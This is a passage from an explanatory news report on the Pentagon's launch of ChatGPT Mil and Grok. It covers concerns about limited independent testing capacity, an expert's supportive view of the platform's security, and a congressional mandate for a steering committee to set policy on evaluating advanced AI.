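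Warren wanted answers by 20 July. Six weeks later, the department launched ChatGPT Mil and Grok without publishing a comparison of their accuracy.

In 2025, DefenseScoop reported that outside experts were also worried about how little the Pentagon had explained of its plans to check that frontier models were safe for military use. The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing was shrinking at the time. Hegseth ordered its authorized civilian positions cut from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office later regained some staff. It is best known for testing weapons, so the cut may not have affected GenAI.mil directly, but it left the department with fewer people experienced in independent testing.

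Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, is more supportive of the platform. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that service members need AI to stay competitive and that it can free them for more demanding work. He also said security depends on the combination of hardware, software and "wetware", meaning their users. His institute is helping the Pentagon develop ways to manage AI risks, so he knows the problem well but is not a complete outsider.

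Congress has required a Pentagon steering committee to prepare a broader policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The committee must also analyze how technologies such as AI agents are likely to develop. Its report to Congress is due by the beginning of 2027, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. The mandate focuses on systems much more capable than an office chatbot, and the committee may leave ChatGPT Mil out.
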